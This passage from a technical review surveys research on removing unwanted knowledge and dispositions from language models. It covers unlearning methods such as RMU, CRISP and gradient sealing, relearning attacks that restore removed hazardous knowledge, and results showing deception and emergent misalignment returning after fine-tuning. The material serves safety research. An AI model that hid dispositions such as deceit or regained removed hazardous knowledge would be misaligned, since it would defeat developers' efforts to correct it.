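| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
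| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

For insecure code, the slope was no larger than for a random direction. Once the model had a dedicated way to write such code, the persona no longer helped it do so, so training would put little pressure on a block. For the three kinds of advice, the loss still depended on the persona at the end of training. These were single runs without a block, so they don't establish what would happen with one. But financial advice, one of the three kinds, is also the data on which BLOCK-EM eventually failed. A longer run with the block on insecure code would test whether it lasts when the slope is near zero.

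## Can a behaviour the model already has be removed for good?

The methods covered so far mostly act while the model is learning something unwanted. Often, though, the developer finds the problem only in the finished model, or wants to remove something the model learned from its original training text, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Researchers call this kind of removal machine unlearning. They have mostly studied removing knowledge, which multiple-choice questions can measure, so there is much less evidence about removing a disposition such as flattery or deceit.

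### Suppression and removal

A model that stops giving dangerous answers may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have stopped expressing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls the second case behavioural suppression. True forgetting would have to withstand someone who can read and change the model's parameters, which the survey describes as an open challenge. Ordinary post-training seems to fall well short of this. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), methods such as DPO hide dangerous knowledge with minimal changes to the parameters, and the knowledge can come back by accident.

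The usual test of whether removal is permanent is to retrain the model briefly on some of the removed material and see how fast the rest returns. Because retraining may teach the material again, researchers can split the removed facts into two sets that give no clues about each other, retrain on one set and test on the other. If a developer removes 100 unrelated facts and retraining on 80 of them brings back most of the other 20, the model must still have had those 20 in some form. Researchers can also compare the model with one that never saw the material. If the model that had the material removed learns it much faster, the removal was incomplete.

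### Scrambling the representations

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced a widely used set of questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. RMU uses hazardous documents as a forget set and ordinary encyclopedia text as a retain set, and minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h - h^0\|^2$$

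Here $h$ is the activations at one chosen layer, $h^0$ is their value in a frozen copy of the model, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets how far to push the activations along it. The first term sends the activations for any hazardous text to the same meaningless point, so later layers get little usable information from them. The second keeps the activations for other text where they were. Training updates only the chosen layer and the two before it.

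An earlier version of RMU pushed the activations in a direction meant to represent ignorance. The researchers built this direction by comparing the prompts "You are a novice at [topic]" and "You are an expert at [topic]". They later found that the benefit came from making the activations very large, and that a random direction worked just as well. RMU can therefore be used with very little understanding of a model's internals, although it does require access to them.

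In the original tests, RMU cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell by only one point. Results were similar for Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. But RMU also removed much of Zephyr's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B, Zephyr's base model, on the cybersecurity documents brought the removed knowledge back.

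Before that retraining test, the researchers had trained linear probes on unlearned models and could read the answers only slightly better than chance. They took this as a sign that RMU had not merely hidden the knowledge. The retraining result makes that hard to accept, and it suggests that a probe's failure to find knowledge doesn't confirm that the knowledge is gone. The researchers also note that their threat model excludes retraining. A company that never releases its model's parameters can apply RMU just before offering the model to users.

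Later studies found more damage to other abilities. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B. This lowered accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 12 points. Retraining on 80% of the removed material raised accuracy on the remaining 20% to 54.6%, almost the original level.

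In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) wrote questions on safe topics close to the hazardous ones. After the unlearning method RMU was applied to biology, Zephyr's accuracy on the safe biology questions fell from 98% to 47%, although its MMLU score barely changed. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 100% to 26%. A human expert checked only the cybersecurity questions, so the biology figures are less certain, but RMU did similar damage in both subjects.

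RMU did much better against clever prompting. The worst-case prompts in Diamant and colleagues' tests raised Llama's accuracy on hazardous biology only from 25% to 28%, while a model treated with SimNPO, a method that trains on outputs, went from 26% to 60%. Some of this resistance may come from the damage, since a model that can no longer discuss a subject is hard to trick into discussing it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) suggests that RMU also resists because attacks that search for prompts by following gradients probably get little useful information from scrambled activations. In that paper's tests of models unlearned this way, however, retraining on a small amount of relevant text fully restored the knowledge.

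*Representational Inertia* (2026) copied the original model's activations into an RMU-treated model, one layer at a time. Copying them at layer 6 restored accuracy on hazardous biology to its original level, even though two of the layers RMU had edited came later. The rest of the network could evidently still use the knowledge. But the copied activations may have supplied that knowledge, so the experiment doesn't prove that the unlearned model had kept it.

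### Editing the place where facts are looked up

RMU changes a few layers without first finding out what they do. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) first located the parts of the network that retrieve a fact and then edited only those. They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One task was to make the model give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes.

When a model reads an athlete's name, some layers look up the sport and add it to the activations. Later components extract it and write it as the answer. Guo's group trained a probe at each layer to predict the sport, and inferred that the lookup happens in the layers where accuracy rose sharply. They then trained only the MLP blocks in those layers, the parts that process each token separately. The loss rewarded a new answer and included terms to preserve other facts and general language ability.

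Causal tracing, a more common way to locate a fact, ranks components by how much they affect the output. It tends to pick out the components that extract the answer. Editing those leaves the looked-up fact in the activations, where other components may still extract it. After such edits, probes on early layers could still identify the athlete's true sport almost every time.

Guo's group retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. When they had used causal tracing to choose where to edit, up to 63% of the forgotten information came back, compared with about 20% when they had edited the lookup layers. The lookup edits also carried over better to multiple-choice questions and, in tests on a second set of facts, did slightly less damage to similar facts. The evidence for the difference in relearning comes only from the athlete task, because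 the other tasks could not distinguish the methods.

Finding the lookup layers for one narrow type of fact also took careful manual analysis. Nobody has similarly located the parts of a model responsible for something as diffuse as expertise in virology, or for a disposition such as sycophancy.

### Suppressing features in the weights

A developer can switch off sparse-autoencoder features while the model runs, but anyone who has the parameters can switch them on again. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) instead trained the suppression into the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, in three steps.

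1. Run hazardous and harmless texts from the same field through the model. Keep the features that are active on many more tokens of the hazardous texts.
2. From these, keep only features whose total activity on the hazardous texts is also several times larger, so that a feature common in both kinds of text drops out.
3. Train a low-rank add-on that lowers the chosen features on hazardous text while preserving the activations on harmless text.

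The loss is

$$L = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[a_i + \lambda \bar{a}\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h - h^0\|^2 + \gamma\,L_{\text{coherence}}$$

where $a_i$ is the value of a chosen feature and $\bar{a}$ is the average over all features at that token. The last term holds the final layer's activations steady on a few fluent sentences about the subject, so that the model can still write about it sensibly.

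CRISP lowered Llama's accuracy on hazardous biology from 68.3% to 30.9%, and its accuracy on ordinary biology from 76.8% to 74.1%. RMU lowered accuracy on hazardous biology slightly less, but lowered accuracy on ordinary biology more, to 67.8%. The difference between the two methods was smaller on cybersecurity. Both methods made Llama's writing less fluent, though CRISP did less damage. When asked to continue the harmless phrase "Viral replication requires host cells", the RMU-treated model produced a string of disconnected words, while the CRISP-treated model wrote a normal sentence about viral proteins.

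Ashuach and colleagues also found two chosen features in Gemma whose automatic labels were about flowers and a financial crisis. The first was also active on texts about viral replication, and the second on texts about poisoning and terrorism, so a developer who picked features by their labels would have missed both.

Their main experiments include no retraining test, and they call resistance to deliberate extraction an open question. That resistance may not be strong, since BLOCK-EM used a similar penalty and misalignment still came back with longer training. CRISP changes the model's parameters, so its effects last until someone trains the model again, but they aren't necessarily hard to reverse.

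### Why the knowledge comes back

Some methods add neurons that suppress a behaviour but leave in place the ones that produce it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that a standard method had created many neurons that suppress the answer the model was meant to forget, while the neurons that support that answer had also grown stronger. Other methods change only the model's later processing. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), activations stayed almost the same through the first two thirds of the layers, so the model seems to have processed the sensitive text much as before and then written something else.

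Xiao and colleagues offer a more general explanation. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along thousands of others. In a simplified model of training, unlearning mostly changes the high-variance directions, and retraining on similar text quickly reverses those changes. If activations vary along direction $k$ with variance $\sigma_k^2$, the share of the change that $T$ steps of retraining undo is roughly

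$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Suppose $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 0.5 for a high-variance direction and 0.005 for a low-variance one. After ten steps, retraining has undone 99% of the change along the first direction and 5% along the second. In Llama-3.1-8B, measured recovery along high-variance directions was often above 90%.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the highest-variance directions before computing the unlearning loss, so training has to change the remaining directions. They combined it with a technique from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025). That technique removes the parts of each update that are common to many texts, since those parts probably have little to do with the unwanted fact. Their experiments used both RMU and MLP Breaking, a loss that penalises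 MLP outputs for pointing in the same direction as in the original model. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B on the cybersecurity questions.

| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
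| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

With the best combination, the model forgot the material, kept nearly all of its general knowledge and regained less than six points. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and MCU on its own barely helped. Removing an equal number of random directions instead of the high-variance ones left accuracy at 37.6% after retraining, about the same as with CIR alone, which supports the explanation. MLP Breaking's poor result by itself suggests that targeting MLP blocks, where models seem to store many facts, isn't enough to make an edit last.

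Xiao's group measured only resistance to retraining, so a model treated this way might still give in to clever prompts.

### Copying the behaviour into fresh parameters

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can behave exactly as intended after unlearning without having lost the unwanted ability. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. To remove the Korean, they then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same happened with arithmetic, where the unwanted abilities were multiplication and division.

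Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. When a model with random starting parameters was distilled from the English-only model, it copied the behaviour without inheriting the old parameters, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Developers usually don't have a model that never learned the unwanted behaviour, so Lee and colleagues tried distilling unlearned models. This also made relearning much slower, whether the unlearning had used RMU or either of two methods that train on outputs. It worked less well when the unlearned model was a poor teacher, as with RMU in the arithmetic setting, which had damaged abilities the researchers wanted to keep.

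Training a new model from scratch is expensive. Their cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model's parameters and then repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = 1$ only noise is left. A larger $\alpha$ slows relearning but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the compute that training from scratch did and needed labels for only 0.01% of the data.

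That result comes from small models built for the purpose. On Gemma-2-2B and the weapons questions, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training.

They point out that developers already distil large models into smaller ones, so unlearning the large model first would add little work. But the benefit depends on the small model's prior training. If it has already been trained on the same web text, it may have the unwanted knowledge before distillation begins, and their bilingual experiment suggests that imitating the large model would only hide that knowledge.

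### Sealing the gradients

Developers who release a model's parameters need protection against later training they cannot see. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, argue that how much of a capability a model shows now is a poor predictor of how easily it will learn more. They applied RMU to a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that had never seen certain facts about fictional authors. The model's score on a measure of how easily it reproduces the target answers rose from 3.2% at release to 25.7% after training on related facts.

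Their method tries to weaken the gradient that such training would use. In many language models, an MLP block contains gates. Each computes a number $u = w \cdot h$ and passes it through a function called SiLU, $\phi(u) = u\,\sigma(u)$. By the chain rule, the gradient for the gate's weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = g\,\phi'(u)\,h$$

where $g$ collects everything that comes after the gate. The slope $\phi'(u)$ is 0.5 at $u = 0$, about −0.03 at $u = -5$ and about −0.0004 at $u = -10$. If $u$ is far below zero on forbidden text, training on that text hardly changes the gate.

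To find the right gates, the researchers briefly train a disposable copy on forbidden text and note which gates' values of $u$ rise most. They then return to the original model and add a penalty on those gates,

$$L_{\text{seal}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{ReLU}(u - \tau)^2\big]$$

with a negative threshold $\tau$. The full loss also suppresses forbidden answers directly and preserves normal ones.

In the test on fictional authors, where the defender and the attacker had different facts, the results varied greatly by model. For Llama-3.2-1B, the highest score an attacker could reach without damaging the model's other abilities fell from 50.1% to 27.9%, while the best rival method lowered it to 30.5%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the largest Qwen model tested, it fell only from 98.5% to 98.4%.

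The retraining in the weapons-knowledge tests was probably too mild to show which removals would last. After it, sealed Zephyr-7B scored 34.1% on hazardous biology, compared with 65.4% for the unprotected model, but ordinary RMU scored 34.8% and all eight rival methods stayed below 40%. In Xiao's experiments on Llama, by contrast, retraining took an RMU-treated model from 26.7% back up to 49.8% on hazardous biology.

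The seal was also partial. In the smallest Qwen model, it reduced the average slope at the chosen gates by about 24% on forbidden text and 11% on ordinary text. Three sealed models still learned harmless economics material about as well as unsealed ones, which matters because people release parameters so that others can train them further.

### From facts to dispositions

The first evidence on dispositions is discouraging. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports that after deception was removed from open models, ordinary fine-tuning on a few dozen examples brought it back. The removal also made models worse at keeping a surprise or staying in character, which tests of knowledge would not detect. McGrath's worry about sycophancy and theory of mind also applies here. While a model can do without most facts about dangerous viruses, it needs much of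 what makes deception possible to write fiction or understand a con artist.

Relearning tests are harder to interpret for a disposition. Guo's group found a similar problem with facts when they changed the sport of every basketball player in their data. Retraining on half the players restored the rest, whichever components they had edited. They considered the test unfair because a model could reasonably generalise from the first half to the second. A disposition such as "deceive the user" is also a general rule, so a few examples may be enough to teach it to a model that never followed it. In emergent misalignment, for example, a clean model can readily pick up a broad bad disposition from narrow data. A fast return is therefore evidence of incomplete removal only if a comparable model that never had the behaviour would learn it more slowly.

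Removing a disposition such as deceptiveness can't stop someone from deliberately training it back in. A developer is more likely to worry that it will return by accident during later training on something else. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) offers encouraging evidence that this can be avoided. Researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on three behavioural profiles, each with a pair of linked behaviours, and then made it unlearn one behaviour from each pair. After further training on the other behaviour, that behaviour appeared in 98–100% of answers, while the unlearned one stayed at 0%. The behaviours were artificial and the unlearning came soon after the model had acquired them, so an old habit tied to many others may be harder to remove.

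Studies of removing knowledge from models give mixed evidence. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back content a model was trained to forget, mainly when the data resembles that content in sentence structure. In *Beyond Forgetting*, training on unrelated text did not restore the removed knowledge. A developer who has removed a disposition would therefore need to test for it again after each later stage of training, including stages that seem unrelated.

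Distillation may also work less well for removing dispositions than for removing knowledge. An English-only teacher gives a student almost nothing to learn Korean from, but a disposition can affect answers on every subject. If unlearning has only suppressed a trait in the teacher, faint traces could pass to the student through answers that don't visibly show it, as in the cases *GhostBusters* describes. Lee's experiments can't settle this because they tested only languages, arithmetic and weapons knowledge. The steering results from Grant's group don't settle it either. Further training sharply lowered the score for an existing evil trait, but a low score alone doesn't show how quickly the trait would return.

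## Can training be pushed towards a general solution instead of a memorised one?

It is hard to remove something a model has already learned, so a developer would prefer training to produce the right solution from the start. In the Canberra example, where every user's belief is true, a model could memorise the answer to each training question, but this wouldn't help it with new questions. It could also learn the shortcut of agreeing with the user, which works only while users' beliefs are true, as they are in the training data. The general solution is to check whether the user's belief is true.

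The general solution isn't always better. No rule would let a model work out the capital of Australia, so it has to memorise it. In emergent misalignment, the general lesson is harmful, and a developer would rather the model learned only the narrow one.

Most research on whether networks memorise or generalise comes from outside the post-training of language models. The clearest results are from toy networks trained from scratch on puzzles.

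### How a small network moves from memorising to a rule

In modular addition, numbers wrap round after a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13 with a limit of 113, because the ordinary sum is 126, and 126 minus 113 is 13. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered every training pair correctly but got nearly all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to almost 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

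The researchers then worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number $a$ into an angle $wa$ on a circle, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. It adds two angles with a standard identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score that adds up several waves:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

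The weight $\alpha_k$ sets how much each wave counts. Every wave peaks at the right answer. The main network used five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs more than one because a single wave scores some wrong answers almost as high as the right one. For 55 + 71, the wave with $k = 14$ scores the right answer, 13, at 1 and the wrong answer 21 at 0.998. If all five waves count equally, 13 scores 5 and 21 scores only about 1.4.

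Removing these five waves from the network's output reduced its performance to chance, while removing everything else improved it slightly. Nanda and colleagues could therefore look for the rule in earlier versions of the network, using two losses. The restricted loss measures how well the network does with only the five waves. The excluded loss measures how well it does on the training pairs without them, which shows how much it still relies on memorised answers.

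| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | It memorises the training pairs and doesn't use the five waves | Mostly wrong |
| 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, as the rule takes over from memorised answers | Still mostly wrong |
| 9,400–14,000 | The weights left over from memorising shrink | Accuracy jumps |

The model had therefore learned the rule well before this showed in its test scores. Presumably the leftover memorised parts were still interfering with its answers to new pairs.

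The change depended on weight decay, a common training setting that penalises large weights by pulling every parameter towards zero. With less weight decay the networks took much longer to grok, and without any pressure towards small weights they didn't grok at all. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, one explanation is that a memorising circuit and a generalising one compete, and the generalising one is more efficient because it doesn't need more weight for each added example, as memorising does. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when it continues training on much less data. Researchers have also caused or prevented grokking by controlling the size of the network's initial parameters, which can be done without examining its internals.

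Training pressure towards the more efficient solution can favour a worse one. In emergent misalignment, learning to behave badly in general seems to be more efficient than learning to do so only on the narrow training task, so the same pressure could favour the broader misalignment.

Using such measures to control training would also be difficult. Nanda and colleagues derived theirs from the finished network and then applied them to earlier stages, so they had to know the rule before they could track how it formed. The analysis took a lot of manual work, covered only one task, and couldn't predict when the jump would come. Even on this task, networks don't always learn the same rule. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza", and a measure built for one might miss the other.

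### Choosing data to favour one rule

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to make a network learn a chosen solution by changing its training data. One of their tasks has the same structure as the Canberra example. A small network is trained to classify whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested, as in `(())`. The training data leave out sequences such as `))((`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so a network can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just checking that the numbers are equal. Testing the network on the left-out sequences shows which rule it learned, because a network that only counts brackets will accept them.

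Wang and Murfet's method relies on a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of parameter settings near a solution whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's own. Then

$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\log_2 \frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}$$

$\lambda$ is 1 if halving the allowed loss halves the volume, and 2 if it cuts the volume to a quarter. When $\lambda$ is low, many slightly different settings work almost equally well.

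In theory, an ideal Bayesian learner that sees $n$ examples, and has two solutions $A$ and $B$ that fit them equally well, prefers the one with the lower coefficient. Leaving out smaller terms, the odds are

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} \approx n^{\lambda_B - \lambda_A}$$

With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5 between the coefficients, the odds favour $A$ by about 100 to 1. Ordinary training is not Bayesian, but Wang and Murfet hypothesise that it resembles Bayesian learning. If they are right, a developer can discourage a solution by choosing data that raise its coefficient relative to the alternative's.

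To find such data, they measure how a small change in the training data, $dh$, changes a set of internal measurements, $d\mu$. A matrix $\chi$ records the effects, and inverting it gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a wanted internal change:

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

Here $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which serves as an inverse when the matrix isn't square. For the bracket task, this simplifies to comparing how much adding more of one sequence raises the coefficients of counting and nesting. If counting's coefficient rises by 3 and nesting's by 1, the sequence favours nesting.

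1. Take 30 trained networks, ranging from pure counters to networks that check nesting, and measure how each training sequence would affect them.
2. Look at the sequences with the largest differences. Some were almost nested, with two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(())))`. Others had nearly equal counts and spent most of their length with more brackets closed than opened.
3. Generate many more sequences of one kind, add them to the data, and train 100 new networks. Repeat for the other kind.

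On the original data, the networks classified an average of 31% of the left-out sequences correctly. With more almost-nested sequences, the average fell to 0.4% and all 100 networks learned to count. With more almost-equal sequences, the average rose to 49.7%. The two rules gave the same label to every added sequence, so the new data gave the networks no direct evidence of which rule was right.

However, the method was much better at producing the shortcut than the general rule. The improvement also came about in an unintended way. The almost-equal sequences were supposed to make counting more complex, but they lowered the coefficients of both solutions, nesting's more than counting's. Wang and Murfet suspect that their changes to the data were too large for the theory, which deals with very small changes.

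The researchers also needed networks that had already learned each rule, and they used the left-out sequences to identify those networks. A developer with those sequences could add them to the training data instead. Patterning would be more useful if a developer could recognise the wanted solution from a model's internals but couldn't write examples that single it out.

Wang and Murfet's other main experiment used a language model with 3 million parameters, again trained from scratch. They targeted the induction circuit, which continues a repeated phrase. If "the cat" has appeared earlier in a text, the circuit helps the model predict "cat" after the next "the". Giving zero weight to the tokens most closely tied to the circuit almost entirely prevented it from forming. Giving them two or four times the usual weight made it form sooner. Suppressing the circuit also affected how the model handled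 word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Wang and Murfet say that the measurements take a lot of computation and that larger models will need more efficient methods.

### Deleting the weights that few texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited much larger models after training and did not change the training itself. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which is high in directions where moving the weights raises the loss steeply.

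Memorising a text creates high curvature for that text, because small changes to the weights disrupt the model's recall of it. But different memorised texts depend on different directions in the weights. A direction with a curvature of 100 for one text and zero for 999 others averages only 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 5 for all 1,000 texts averages 5. So over a large sample, directions with low average curvature are more likely to be used for memorisation, and those with high average curvature for skills used across many texts.

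A 7-billion-parameter model has too many directions to measure them all separately, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. For one weight matrix $W$, let $a$ be the activations that enter it and $g$ the gradient at its output. The gradient for the matrix is $g a^\top$, and its size along a component $u v^\top$ is $(u \cdot g)(v \cdot a)$. The average square of this number estimates the curvature. K-FAC treats the two factors as independent:

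$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot g)^2 (v \cdot a)^2\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(u \cdot g)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot a)^2\big]$$

The researchers choose the eigenvectors of $\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$ and $\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ as the directions $u$ and $v$, because these make the averages simplest to separate. The curvature of each component is then the product of two eigenvalues, one from each matrix. They rank the components by curvature, keep the fewest top components that reach a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. For example, if one matrix has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and the other has 3 and 1, the products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which total 20. Keeping 60% of the curvature means keeping the first component and deleting the other three.

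Merullo and colleagues applied this to three layers of Olmo 2 7B, using statistics from about 20 million tokens. They tested it on passages the model could recite from its training text and on famous quotations. They compared it with BalancedSubnet, which uses labelled examples of memorised text to learn what to remove, and with a simpler edit that drops the smallest components of the weight matrices without using any data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

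| Edit | Training text recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Smallest components | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Low curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

The curvature edit suppressed quotations that nobody had marked for removal, which BalancedSubnet mostly failed to do. But the simpler edit did about as well on this model, so the results are weaker evidence for curvature in particular than they first seem. Curvature had a clearer advantage on the 1-billion-parameter version, where 27.7% of quotations survived the curvature edit, compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit. Merullo and colleagues also used some memorised passages to decide which layers to edit, so the method still needs some labelled examples.

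The edit damaged some abilities much more than others.

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one problem about the number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. It could still mostly recall facts about common relations, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

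Merullo and colleagues don't know why arithmetic suffered. The model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that it uses on few texts. The method can't distinguish these cases because it measures how widely the model uses a component, not whether the component stores an example or applies a rule. It could therefore delete a general rule that is rarely needed along with the memorised text. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview, McGrath noted that the average also doesn't distinguish a direction that matters a lot to one text from one that matters slightly to all of them.

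Image classifiers provided a cleaner test, because the researchers could make the model memorise wrong answers by giving 10% of the training images random labels. Before the edit, the model gave 81.6% of those images their memorised label and classified 10.5% correctly. After the edit, it gave 3.5% their memorised label and classified 66.5% correctly. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The edit repaired only part of the harm, since a model trained without false labels reached 77.2%.

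Curvature might also serve as a warning during training. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) tracked a related measure in image generators. The models shifted to memorising when curvature on held-out images diverged from curvature on training images. However, curvature peaked only when memorisation was already high, and it couldn't be used to tell how many copies of a particular image the data contained.

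Merullo and colleagues warn that memories are likely to resurface if the edited model is trained further. McGrath suggested using curvature during fine-tuning instead, to keep only the general part of what the model learns, but said Goodfire hadn't really tried it. He thought changing the data was a more promising way to build a "minimal reasoner" that knows few facts. A developer could list an article's facts before the article and leave the list out of the loss, so that the model learns to reason from the facts without being trained to recite them.

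### Blocking spurious cues during fine-tuning

A shortcut often depends on a spurious cue, which correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't a reason for it. Hospital notes contain many possible cues, such as templates, separators and standard phrases. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) tried to block such cues while fine-tuning language models to predict whether a patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital after intensive care. The models are small classifiers that read notes and don't write text. The method, CAST, has four steps.

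1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one layer, using 200,000 hospital notes.
2. Show another language model the ten passages on which each feature is most active, and ask whether the feature concerns the risk of death or only the formatting or anonymising of the notes. Do this three times.
3. Block a feature only if all three answers call it an artefact unrelated to death.
4. Fine-tune the later layers with the blocked features subtracted from the activations, and keep the earlier layers frozen.

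The subtraction is

$$h' = h - \sum_{j \in \text{blocked}} z_j\, d_j$$

where $z_j$ is a feature's value and $d_j$ its direction. This resembles concept ablation fine-tuning, except that CAST keeps the blocking in place when the model is used. Because the earlier layers are frozen, training can't teach them to send a blocked cue along another direction, which is how misalignment seems to have got past BLOCK-EM. A cue that the autoencoder missed still gets through.

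Fewer than 4% of Mu and Chen's 49,832 notes concerned patients who died within the 30 days. The table gives the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is chance. "Text cleaned" means the researchers deleted the visible artefacts from the notes before ordinary fine-tuning. The last two columns are for different kinds of sparse autoencoder.

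| Model and layer | Plain | Text cleaned | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

CAST beat plain fine-tuning in five of the eight cases, usually by a small margin. In ClinicalBERT's layer 11, cleaning the text worked almost as well as the better version of CAST, but it didn't help in the other three rows. CAST won every comparison on F1 at the standard decision threshold. It won only six of the eight when the researchers chose the best threshold for each model, so some of its advantage came from where the standard threshold fell.

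As a control, Mu and Chen blocked an equal number of features related to death. This made ClinicalBERT's predictions worse, while blocking artefacts made them better, so the gain didn't come merely from blocking that many features. But removing medical evidence would be expected to hurt a medical prediction, so blocking random features would have been a stronger test of whether the choice of artefacts mattered.

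The study also didn't test whether blocking artefacts helps when hospitals write their notes differently, the problem that motivated it, because all the notes came from one institution. Accuracy on that institution's notes often rose after the artefacts were blocked. Blocking useful shortcuts should have lowered it, so the rise suggests that many of the blocked features were closer to noise. Mu and Chen call for tests at other hospitals and for experts to review the blocked features, since some artefacts may carry real clinical information.

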